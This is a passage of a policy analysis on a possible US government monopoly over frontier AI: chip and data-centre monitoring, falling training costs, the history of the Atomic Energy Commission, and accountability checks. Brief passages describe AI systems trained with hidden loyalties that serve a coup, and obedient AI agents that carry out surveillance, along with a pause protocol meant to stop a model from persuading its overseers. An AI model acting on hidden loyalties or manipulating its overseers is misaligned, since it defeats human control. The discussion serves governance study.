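A government could try to control private development through controls on chip manufacture, the data centres that house the chips, and the cloud accounts through which customers rent them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) studies how well such controls would work under an international agreement. (GPUs are the chips most developers use to train AI.) A national monopoly would involve the same work: monitoring known chips, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones.

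Chip manufacture is the easiest place to start, because few companies can do it. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory itself, and the Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the finest circuits. Officials could follow every new chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and in an emergency they could halt production. Nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier chips today. But of these companies only Micron is American, so the US government would need help from Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands to enforce its monopoly.

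Tracking new chips would not reveal where the old ones are. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million of the rest, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that around a million chips would still be unaccounted for after further work. In 2024 xAI was training its Grok model on 100,000 chips, so the missing ones could matter a great deal if somebody had gathered them in one place.

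Officials can find large data centres by their heat. A site with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which look out of place beside a fairly small building in satellite images. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in his test and missed all four smaller ones.

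Electricity records have a similar limit. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit, but 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 100 kilowatts. Millions of ordinary businesses also use as much power as a site with 100 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection gets much harder below about 10,000 H100s, although they base this number on a single study and intelligence agencies may do better. They cannot rule out a deliberately hidden facility with about 100,000.

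A government has more ways to investigate at home than abroad. It can demand sales records and electricity bills, search buildings, and pay employees to report their employers. It should therefore find smaller sites at home, but it would have to inspect many innocent businesses to do so.

A site too small to find can still train a useful model. In a real training run, an H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A thousand of them would perform 10^24 operations in about a month, and could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that impressed the industry in January 2025, in about four months.

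A cloud company knows who pays for its chips, how many each customer rents and for how long, and it can often tell from power use and network traffic whether a customer is training a model. A government could make cloud companies check their customers' identities, as banks do, and report large jobs. But a customer can split a job among several accounts or companies, and people who own their chips don't need a cloud account.

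The United States has begun to regulate remote use of advanced AI chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for these chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, published that month. Earlier controls had concentrated on where the chips went, so a Chinese laboratory could rent chips abroad that it could not import. The new rule makes access depend on who the customer is. It does not restrict American customers, but a government monopoly could use a similar licensing system at home and refuse a licence to any data centre that rented out enough chips for an unauthorised frontier training run.

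### Why the barrier wears away

Newer chips perform more operations per dollar and per unit of electricity, so the same frontier training run gradually requires fewer chips and a smaller building.

Developers can also avoid most of the training by starting from an open-weight model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that *fine-tuning*, or further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the computing used for the original training. Developers can also use distillation to copy much of a stronger model's ability, or let a finished model work on a problem for longer, which improves its answers without further training. A legal limit on training compute would not restrict much of this.

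The Chinese company Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 shows how much capability is already outside any government's control. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint test by British and American government evaluators in July 2026, in which Kimi K3 broke all the way through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The task would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten, so keeping weights closed still makes a difference. But a law making the US government the only authorised developer would not remove the copies of Kimi K3 already on people's computers.

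*Distributed training* makes it harder to find the chips. The chips in a training run normally exchange results constantly over very fast connections, so developers put them in one building. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange less data. Frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing improvements to these methods. If the methods become good enough, a developer could train a large model across many small sites, none of which would attract attention.

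How much this erosion matters depends on the danger the government wants to prevent. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that some harms become possible once a model crosses a fixed threshold, for example when it can guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon. A developer with a small fixed budget may eventually reach that threshold, even if the frontier is far ahead. In a contest such as espionage, by contrast, the better model may keep its advantage however good the weaker one becomes. A monopoly could therefore preserve the state's lead for a long time but fail to stop others from gaining a particular dangerous ability.

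### How fast the cost of the same ability falls

Suppose a training run costs $1 billion today, and the cost of training an equally capable model falls by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years, it costs $1 billion divided by *r^t*. If *r* is 4, the cost after five years is $1 billion divided by 1,024, or just under $1 million. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed in 2025 that *r* was about 4, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

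The best current estimate is faster. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026), Anson Ho guesses that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and gives an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. His estimate covers all of training, including the later stages that teach a model to reason. It excludes the falling price of chips, so the dollar cost should fall slightly faster.

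| Yearly fall in training compute | Cost after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold (low end of Ho's range) | $500 million | $125 million | $31 million |
| Fourfold | $250 million | $16 million | $1 million |
| Tenfold (Ho's best guess) | $100 million | $1 million | $10,000 |
| Fiftyfold (high end) | $20 million | $8,000 | $3 |

These figures are for training a model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures the price of using a finished model, which is also falling quickly, but a monopoly on development depends on how many people can afford to make a model, not use one.

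Training today's best model for $3 in 2031 is unrealistic, and training it for $10,000 probably is too. Estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold improvement per year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases the much higher figure in its title on the cheapest models to reach each level of ability, and weights those levels partly by judgement.

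Small developers outside a monopoly would probably see a slower fall than tenfold, for two reasons. The first is that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to just two innovations of this kind. One was the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Ho describes an experiment in which a modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an older design in a tiny training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger.

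The second reason is that much of the improvement probably comes from better data, including data that developers generate with stronger models. Outsiders can generate such data now because companies sell access to their best models and publish the weights of others. If a state kept its best model secret, outsiders couldn't use it to generate data. The cost of catching up would still fall, but perhaps more slowly than it has in an open industry.

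Even the slow end of Ho's range is a problem for a lasting monopoly. If the cost halves each year, a $1 billion training run costs about $1 million after ten years. Sytsma (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a RAND study, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, using an economic model in which people compare the value of an AI ability with the cost of getting it. As the cost falls, more people find the ability worth getting, so the government has more people to watch even if its policy stays the same. Sytsma concludes that export controls and cloud rules delay the spread of these abilities, and that governments should use the delay to build defences and control the other things an attacker needs, such as laboratory materials for a biological weapon.

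### How a falling limit could reach universities

A government that wants to keep a given AI capability out of private hands has to keep lowering its limit on training compute. Suppose it bans private training above 10^26 operations, the threshold used in several American rules and bills. If the compute needed for the same capability falls tenfold a year, the limit has to drop to 10^24 after two years and 10^22 after four. If it falls fourfold a year, the limit has to reach those levels after a little over three years and nearly seven years.

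The first limit would barely affect universities, because they cannot afford training runs of that size. The second would restrict the best-equipped universities, since the 300 H100s that Princeton bought in 2024 could reach 10^24 operations in just over three months. The third would affect ordinary academic work. Stanford HAI (2024) found that academics with access to such chips typically had one to eight, and eight H100s can perform 10^22 operations in about five weeks.

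*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits that would start near this level. It calls for a worldwide halt led by the United States and China, rather than a monopoly. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. A professor with eight chips could keep them, but would need approval for a training run long enough to exceed 10^22 operations.

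Lowering the limit is not enough if research keeps reducing the computing that training needs. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, and they warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer saved about as much computing as two years of normal progress, and an entirely new approach might need far less computing than today's methods.

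Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict the research itself, even though they consider this "normally a bad idea". The restrictions would cover work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify. Researchers could still work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would interview researchers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted work.

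The strongest argument for expecting a monopoly to exclude universities is that a government might well fear a paper that showed thousands of people how to build a frontier model for a hundredth of the price. It would have little reason to fear that a professor might build one. Academic papers on efficient training could matter more under a monopoly, because companies already keep many of their best methods secret and the state project would presumably publish nothing. A government that wanted to protect its monopoly could move this research into its own project and stop funding or permitting it elsewhere.

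The exclusion would still be partial, because a historian who uses a language model or a doctor who trains a small program to read scans does nothing to make frontier training cheaper. The government would also struggle to draw the boundary. If Ho is right that much of the progress comes from better data, a ban on algorithm research alone would miss an important cause, but extending it to data would cover much harmless work. Foreign researchers would keep publishing unless their governments agreed to similar rules. In the United States, officials could withdraw grants far more easily than ban publication.

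The argument also depends on what the government wants the monopoly to do. If it only wants to stay ahead, it can raise the limit as its own models improve and accept that others will reach today's abilities in a few years, which would take very little from universities. It has to lower the limit only if some ability is too dangerous for private developers ever to have, and no vaccine, software repair or control on materials can make it tolerable. The ability to help amateurs start pandemics might qualify, but the ability to write good software would not.

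### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) asks whether governments could still impose major restrictions on AI if they later decided they needed them. It considers a system that would ban large training runs, keep all big clusters of chips in monitored data centres, and restrict research that undermined these limits. It lists 15 developments that could make this system fail, in four groups: governments lose track of the chips, small training runs become dangerous, someone creates a catastrophically dangerous model, or political leaders become unwilling to act.

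Barnett thinks governments could reverse some of these developments, for example by monitoring chips better or accepting international inspections they had earlier refused. Others would be almost impossible to undo, because nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once its weights are public or make researchers forget a cheaper training method.

A dangerous model would cause serious problems even if its developer never released it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Developers also make many copies of a model during training, and one that had deleted them all could not prove it to a rival government. Barnett therefore thinks governments should prevent the training of such models rather than try to control who runs them, which would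 mean monitoring very small groups of chips.

Theft of model weights is a serious problem for a government monopoly, whose purpose is to let the state train models that are too dangerous for everyone else. A spy or employee who copied the weights could use them without a large data centre. The government would still have its monopoly on training, but it would have lost control of the ability it was trying to protect. Good security could make theft less likely, and a single project would leave fewer places to guard than several would, but it would also give foreign spies an obvious target.

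Barnett makes five recommendations for governments that want to keep the option of restraint:

- Find out where existing AI chips are, stop smuggling, and require new chips to report their location.
- Keep chip manufacture in few places, mainly by controlling exports of the equipment that makes chips.
- Develop reliable ways to tell whether a chip is training a model or only running one.
- Follow the progress of AI through compulsory reports from companies, protection for whistleblowers, and perhaps permanent inspectors.
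- Begin talks, especially between the United States and China, about sharing information and verifying each other's promises.

Barnett wants governments to start now because nobody knows how many untracked chips or efficient methods would be too many, and they might discover the limit only after passing it. He may be too pessimistic about how quickly the option will disappear, since the estimates he cites for the yearly gain in training efficiency range from threefold to sixtyfold. But his measures are fairly modest compared with a halt or a takeover, and most would be useful even if governments never imposed either. The same chip registers and inspectors would make a monopoly easier to enforce.

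One of his suggestions could increase a government's power over universities well before any monopoly existed. To keep chips where officials can monitor them, he would limit small buyers' direct purchases and encourage them to rent computing power through the cloud. This could give many academics access to better machines than they have now. But a future government could then stop their experiments by telling a few cloud companies to close their accounts.

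## Who would hold a state developer to account?

A private AI developer faces pressure from regulators, courts, customers, investors, rivals, departing staff, outside researchers and the press. Most of them would have less power over a government that was developer, customer and regulator at once, and secrecy would remove much of the power they had left. Unlike a company, a government is accountable to voters and subject to open-records laws, but both checks work only if people can find out what it is doing.

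### Which checks would survive

The table compares the checks on American developers today with those on a federal monopoly that worked openly or in secret.

| Check | Private developer today | Open state monopoly | Secret state monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Federal and state agencies can investigate | The government supervises itself | Only officials with clearances can look |
| Courts | Customers, victims and states can sue | Legal immunity blocks many lawsuits | The government can also withhold evidence |
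| Customers | Can change supplier | Have no other domestic supplier | Are all inside the government |
| Investors | Can refuse new money | Congress controls the budget | Few members of Congress see the details |
| Rivals | Can win customers and staff | Only foreign ones remain | Only foreign ones remain |
| Staff who leave | Can join a rival and speak out | Can speak out, but not join a domestic rival | Risk prison if they reveal secrets |
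| Outside researchers | Can test released models | Can test what the state releases | Have nothing to test |
| Press | Relies on sources and court filings | Can also use open-records laws | Relies on leaks that may be crimes |
| Voters | Can only influence companies through laws | Can replace the government | Have to vote without the facts |

Congress has passed few laws on frontier AI, so US states are important regulators. Dean Ball, speaking on The Cognitive Revolution, praised the similar transparency rules for frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois. A state can make a company publish its safety plans, but it cannot regulate the federal government unless Congress agrees.

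People can sue the federal government only where Congress has allowed it, and the main law on injuries excludes many harms that result from officials' policy choices. Secrecy is another obstacle. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the air force withhold its report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians killed in it. The report, made public about half a century later, described maintenance failures and revealed little about the secret equipment on board.

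A company can also resist the government. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, sued over the punishment that followed and won one of its two cases. The head of a state laboratory could resign rather than follow an order, but the laboratory could hardly sue the government that owned it.

Staff can currently leave and say why. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) describes how Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and announced that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher still at Anthropic, replied publicly that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. Employees of a secret project could perhaps express the same fears in general terms, but they could not describe the experiments behind them.

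### The Atomic Energy Commission's conflicting jobs

The United States once made a single agency both the promoter and the regulator of a dangerous technology. The 1954 Atomic Energy Act told the Atomic Energy Commission to continue making weapons, encourage commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) concludes that these jobs were incompatible within one agency. The Commission put weapons and promotion first, and the public gradually lost confidence in its safety work. Walker and Wellock wrote as historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which inherited that safety work.

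Officials at the Atomic Energy Commission cared about safety, partly because they knew one bad accident could destroy the industry. But they also feared strict rules would discourage investors. In 1955 Willard Libby, one of the commissioners, said the "great hazard" was that unnecessary regulation would kill nuclear power at birth. The Commission let companies start building a reactor before they had settled every safety question, as long as there was "reasonable assurance" that it could run safely. This was defensible for a new technology, but it meant that a company might have spent a fortune before the Commission decided whether the finished plant was safe.

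The first serious dispute came in 1956, when a group of electricity companies applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a type designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it uses, at Lagoona Beach, Michigan. The Commission's panel of outside experts had reservations, but the Commission granted a construction permit. The Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. In 1966 part of the reactor's fuel melted, although little radiation escaped.

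In 1959 The Harvard Crimson's *Atomic Power* criticized the Commission's "monopoly of fact-finding" and supported a proposal to let an outside body set radiation standards. According to the NRC's *Our History*, a growing number of critics in the 1960s thought the rules on radiation, reactor safety, plant location and the environment were too weak. Two of the most effective critics, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, worked at the Commission's Livermore laboratory. From 1969 they argued in articles, books and licensing hearings that the low levels of radiation from normally operating reactors could cause cancer and genetic damage. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019) says the Commission backed down in 1971 and proposed stricter limits.

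By 1974, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should promote and regulate it. On 11 October of that year, President Ford signed the law that broke up the Atomic Energy Commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation in January 1975, while a new energy research agency took over development and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

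The break-up shows that a democracy can correct this kind of conflict, but the correction took 20 years. It also did more to separate the government from private power stations than to improve supervision of the government's own work. The Department of Energy continued to oversee safety at its own weapons plants, which are the closest equivalent to a state AI laboratory. In 1988 Congress created an independent board to examine them. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the department must let the board in and answer its recommendations, but it can reject them.

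### What Congress could and could not do

Congress had an unusually strong committee to watch the Atomic Energy Commission. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had 18 members from both houses and controlled all atomic energy legislation. The Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee enforced this duty aggressively. From 1951, some decisions, such as sharing secret data with other countries, had to wait 30 days so that the committee could try to block them. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes the committee as one of the most powerful in the history of Congress.

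The committee used this power to get its way. In the 1950s, the Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, withheld information from it because he also advised the president in confidence. The committee fought him until he declined another term, and it made his successor promise to follow its approach before it would confirm him. It also took part in decisions before they were final, so the executive could not present it with a finished policy.

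But for most of its history the committee wanted more nuclear power, as the Commission did. Its members rarely asked whether the whole programme was going too fast, and often pushed for it to go faster. When public concern about safety grew in the 1970s, the committee began to divide. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called it a "huckster" for the nuclear industry, and Congress abolished it the following year.

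Secrecy also protected the Joint Committee from scrutiny by the rest of Congress. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many nuclear weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out only after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971. Other members of Congress usually had little choice but to trust the Joint Committee. The Congressional Research Service cites scholars who found that it often settled important questions in private negotiations with the executive branch.

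A similar committee for AI might be weaker, because in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down the kind of veto that the Joint Committee had used against the executive. It could still have a right to information, as the House and Senate intelligence committees have had since the 1970s. Yet the public learned about the National Security Agency's mass collection of phone records from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate committee, had known about the programme but could only hint at it.

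### Officials and soldiers who can refuse

Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can delay, resign or warn a journalist. Forethought's 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that advanced AI could let a small group seize power without this cooperation. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed them personally, even when their orders broke the law. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into a model before the army or the civil service adopted it. A few people could also keep the best models to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack better than their opponents.

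A government monopoly would make exclusive access much more likely, because excluding others is its purpose. It would also let a president order obedient systems without having to persuade a company to build them. Its effect on hidden loyalties is less clear. Security officers would have fewer laboratories to watch, but nobody outside the government could examine the models for anything they missed. Leaving AI in private hands would not remove the danger of a coup, because company executives could attempt one too.

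Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, gives a less dramatic example in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*. He imagines that AI agents replace the staff of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, whose leaders could then investigate their political enemies on a large scale. Each agent might audit its target honestly and correctly without knowing that the target was chosen for political reasons. A human inspector who reads the news may notice that all the new targets belong to one party, whereas an AI agent may see only its own file.

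East Germany had to employ a large secret police and recruit about 1% of its population as informants. In Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak writes that AI agents doing this work would not leak or resign. This does not require superintelligence, and he thinks current models could already do much of the work.

Courts would have difficulty reviewing such an agency. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) points out that the law on due process and judicial review assumes a human official made the decision and can give reasons for it. A taxpayer could challenge a mistaken audit, but would find it harder to prove a corrupt motive if no employee had seen the whole list of targets.

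None of this requires a monopoly. A government could automate its tax agency with models bought from a company, and if that company refused, the government could try another. Private developers are therefore a weak check, but a useful one, because a refusal can start a public argument, as Anthropic's did. A monopoly would remove this check because the government would no longer need a private company's agreement.

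Barak would use AI systems to monitor the government, but he does not want them to decide for themselves when to expose it. An AI monitor could read far more documents than a human inspector, and officials could erase its memory afterwards, which might make it safe to show it secrets. He also wants legislators, courts, the press and ordinary citizens to have strong models of their own. This is a good idea, but under a monopoly they would have to get those models from the government they were supposed to watch.

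### Ball's objection to secret testing

Ball worries most that, under the June 2026 order on early access to new models, the government keeps most details of its testing secret and intelligence agencies run most of it. He respects the National Security Agency's skill in cybersecurity, but he fears a future in which officials test models the public has never heard of, against standards nobody is allowed to publish, and then decide which AI abilities people can have.

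He argues on The Cognitive Revolution that the public has a right to know and that secrecy leads to worse decisions. He compares a society to a computer with many processors. Millions of people are working out how to live with each new AI ability, and laws made in public can draw on what they learn. By his rough count, about 20 people in the administration were improvising its AI policy, and 15 of them had little background in the subject. He does not blame them, but he wants Congress and the public involved.

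Ball was about to join OpenAI, which has an interest in keeping the government from controlling its releases, but his argument does not depend on that interest. It applies even more strongly to a monopoly, because the June order covers models that companies plan to release soon, while a state developer might never release its own. Some secrecy is still sensible, since the details of a hacking test could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass it. The government could protect those details and still announce which models it had tested, for which dangers, and with what general result.

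### The case for public ownership

Supporters of state control can fairly reply that private laboratories answer to very few people. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. Staff and investors thus held the board to account, although the board's job was to supervise Altman. Voters cannot remove the head of an AI company, open-records laws do not cover its files, and officials do not receive its audits under the White House accord.

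Competition can also weaken a company's promises. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was pulling ahead. A government with no domestic rivals could set one limit and stop there, provided it was not too afraid of foreign rivals.

Schneier and Sanders argue that OpenAI and Anthropic promised at first to develop AI for humanity, then gave in to market pressure. If investors abandon the companies, Schneier and Sanders want the government to split each one in two. Congress would oversee the researchers, who would work in something like a national laboratory for civil-service pay. Local or regional bodies would run the data centres like water or electricity utilities. The models could be open to inspection, free of advertising and trained only on properly licensed data. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already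 run public AI laboratories. Some readers replied that they would not trust the present administration, or any government, to run such a system.

Ackerman would seize the companies without waiting for them to fail and without paying their owners. He sees the issue as one of sovereignty, because the public cannot tell whether the few men who control the industry are building an "extinction machine" or committing fraud. He wants to use the Defense Production Act, but that act no longer covers seizures of property, and the constitution requires compensation. Expropriation would also not settle who controls the technology next. Ackerman himself objects that AI is becoming part of the security state, and a seizure under a national defence law could strengthen that connection.

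The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's work on public AI offers a less drastic option. The government would build and run its own computing facilities and models and employ its own experts, while private companies kept competing under stricter regulation. A public developer could provide AI where the market did not, and its staff could tell officials when a company was exaggerating. If the government misused its own models, customers and researchers could turn to private companies. This is the best of the three proposals for accountability, because it adds a developer that answers to voters without removing the private ones.

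The democratic case for public ownership is a poor argument for a monopoly justified by AI's dangers. Schneier and Sanders want models that the public can inspect and use, but a government that took over AI because it was too dangerous for private hands would have to keep its best models secret. It would then lose most of the openness that was supposed to make its control democratic.

### Seven safety features

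Hastings-Woodhouse has proposed a detailed set of rules for a centralised American project to build AGI. She takes no position on whether the project should exist. Her seven features are:

- Information escalation: technical teams report at regular intervals, after each large increase in training compute, and whenever a model shows a listed ability.
- Pause protocols: both staff and leaders can stop a training run, and the project needs approval to continue past fixed checkpoints.
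- Board oversight: a civilian board of technical experts approves or blocks the most important decisions.
- Audit and risk monitoring: one team checks whether the project follows its rules, and another estimates the chance of a catastrophe.
- A geopolitics division: analysts track rival countries and plan for crises, including an attempted coup by people inside the project.
- A verification project: a national laboratory develops ways to check whether countries are keeping to an agreement on AI.
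- An automated research plan: the project limits the authority and speed of AI systems that do its research.

She separates the analysts from the developers because developers have a reason to exaggerate a rival's progress. Several Manhattan Project scientists later thought that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them take too many risks. The limit on speed is there because, if AI made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it.

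The most important feature is the board, which Congress would create. The president could nominate its members and the Senate confirm them, as with the NRC. Before training a large model, using it inside the project or giving it wider access, the technical team would have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the step is safe. A supermajority of the board would have to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet make a convincing safety case for models much more capable than today's, so she expects these rules to force long pauses.

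The dissent channel would require leaders to respond to objections from employees and contractors. The NRC has a procedure in which three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, review a technical objection. The employee can appeal, and can stay anonymous by having a representative present the case. Without a duty to respond, leaders can ignore an objection. In 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard organised a petition by Manhattan Project scientists against using the atomic bomb on Japan without warning, but it never reached President Truman.

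The pause rules would work like the cord that any worker in a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line. Any member of the technical staff who suspected immediate danger could order a halt to a training run. The order would go through a duty officer who had no contact with the model, so that the model could not talk the officer out of it. Staff might have to justify the halt within an hour, more senior people would have to approve a longer halt, and the board would make the final decision.

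### What would hold against a determined president

These rules mainly guard against accidents, and they look well suited to that. They would do much less to stop a president from misusing a reliable model. Hastings-Woodhouse deliberately limits the board to technical safety and leaves the strategic use of AI to political leaders. A model that audited the president's enemies without error could pass every safety check. She says the wider risk of concentrated power needs serious attention but is outside the scope of her proposal.

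A president could also change the board. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the NRC, which is one of the models for her design. That year the Supreme Court let his dismissals at several other independent agencies take effect while lawsuits over them continued. Trump had also dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who audit federal departments, in one night in January 2025. A judge later found those dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

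Requiring the board's approval for the project to continue would help protect the board from the president. If he dismissed its members, the work would stop until the Senate confirmed their replacements. A board that could only object would not have this protection, since no one could object while its seats were empty. But the protection would fail if the law allowed temporary members, or if the president's party controlled the Senate and approved whomever he chose.

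The dissent channel would probably fail sooner, because it leads to the people in charge. It helps when leaders don't know about a problem and would want to, but much less when they caused it. Agencies have sometimes retaliated against employees who used such channels despite rules against it, and the government's own whistleblower office calls the legal protection for using them "untested". The main whistleblower law also excludes employees of intelligence agencies. Contractors have protection if they reveal a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove for a risk that experts dispute. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

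Staff could pause a training run against a president's wishes, but only briefly, and the president could replace them. This check would weaken as AI systems took over the research, because fewer people would be there to notice a problem.

Congress's control of money is likely to be a stronger check. The Trump administration has held back research money that Congress approved, but spending tens of billions of dollars that Congress had refused would be much harder. Training a frontier model costs that much, so Congress could stop the next one by refusing to fund it. It would have far less control over finished models, because running a model costs much less than training one, and most of the abuses that Forethought and Barak describe would use finished models.

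The best protection against a determined president therefore comes from outside the project, from other developers, independent courts and people who can test the government's claims. A monopoly would remove the other developers by law.

### What university research adds

University scientists helped expose the weaknesses of the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1972 and 1973 the Commission held long public hearings on the emergency systems that cool a reactor if its normal water supply fails. Henry Kendall, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that began there, challenged the Commission's evidence. They drew on doubts among engineers at the Commission's own laboratories, which they, as outsiders, could pursue in public without risking their jobs.

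Universities also train people who can judge a developer's work without working for it. A board, a court or a congressional committee would need such people, and Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a centralised project might already have recruited many or most of the leading laboratories' staff. She suggests finding board members at independent safety organisations and at CAISI. She is cautious about ordinary academic credentials, because a survey of 111 AI experts found that most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. If a monopoly kept academics away from advanced models, they would understand these risks even less.

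Secrecy would stop outsiders from repeating the state's experiments, which is how scientists usually find one another's mistakes. It would also keep useful warnings from the public. Barak cites Lermen and colleagues, who showed that language models can identify anonymous writers on a large scale. Because they published the result, people can protect themselves and legislators can respond. A secret project could make the same discovery and hand it to an intelligence agency.

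The government could give some professors security clearances, as it has done since 1960 for JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise it on defence. These professors could catch technical errors, and officials might listen to them. But the government would choose whom to clear and could withdraw the clearance of anyone who became troublesome, as it did with Oppenheimer. Cleared professors could not publish what they found or discuss it with most of their colleagues. Other researchers could study only older models and whatever the state released, and would have to guess how far their results applied to the models it kept secret.

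## What would a monopoly do to competition between firms and between states?

A government monopoly would end the competition between American AI companies. That competition pushes them to sell better models for less money, but also to cut corners on safety. Competition with China would continue and might intensify, so whether a monopoly made AI development safer overall would depend a good deal on how Beijing responded.

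### Price, quality and variety

A company that charges much more than its rivals for a similar model soon loses customers, who can often switch by changing a few lines of code. Open-weight models limit its prices further, because anyone with the hardware can run one without paying the developer. Holding back an improvement is also risky when a rival may release the same one next month. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that competition gets advanced technology to more people sooner and more cheaply, and that a single project would lack the incentive to do this. The paper gives no data on prices, but its argument is ordinary economics, and there is little reason to think AI is an exception.

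As the only builder, the state could set whatever price it liked. It might sell access at cost, since a government does not need to make a profit. The more serious problem is that no rival could take its customers if its models were poor. A state that had taken over AI because of the danger would also keep its best models from the public, who could then not buy them even at a low price.

The state would also become a *monopsony*, the only American buyer, for some things that frontier developers need. Researchers who specialised in frontier models would have one employer in the country, so they could not use a rival's offer to get a raise. The government could press Nvidia for lower chip prices, which would save taxpayers money but leave the company with less to spend on its next design. Nvidia would keep some bargaining power, because other companies would still need chips to run existing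 models and foreign developers would still need them to train new models.

Competing laboratories also try different ideas. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, but OpenAI bet more heavily on making transformers larger, and Google had to catch up. With a single developer, one group of managers would have decided whether that bet was worth the money.

A state project can try several approaches at once. The Manhattan Project pursued three ways of enriching uranium, as well as making plutonium, because nobody knew which would work. In 1952 the Atomic Energy Commission opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore, partly to compete with Los Alamos. A state AI project could fund two or three teams, but the same officials would control all the money, and a researcher whose idea they rejected could not take it to another funder.

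Government priorities would probably also change what researchers work on. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, expects state-centred AI programmes to favour weapons and intelligence over health care, climate science and poverty reduction. Research once shared freely across borders would move into closed national laboratories, and open-source projects would lose people, computers and funding. Frazier is writing about countries that want complete domestic control over AI, which is less than a monopoly, and argues more from incentives than from measurements. One proposed remedy is for governments to put about 5% of their military AI budgets into independent endowments for public-interest work. These endowments could keep some civilian research going under a monopoly, provided the law let them use capable models.

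### Thierer's case against government control

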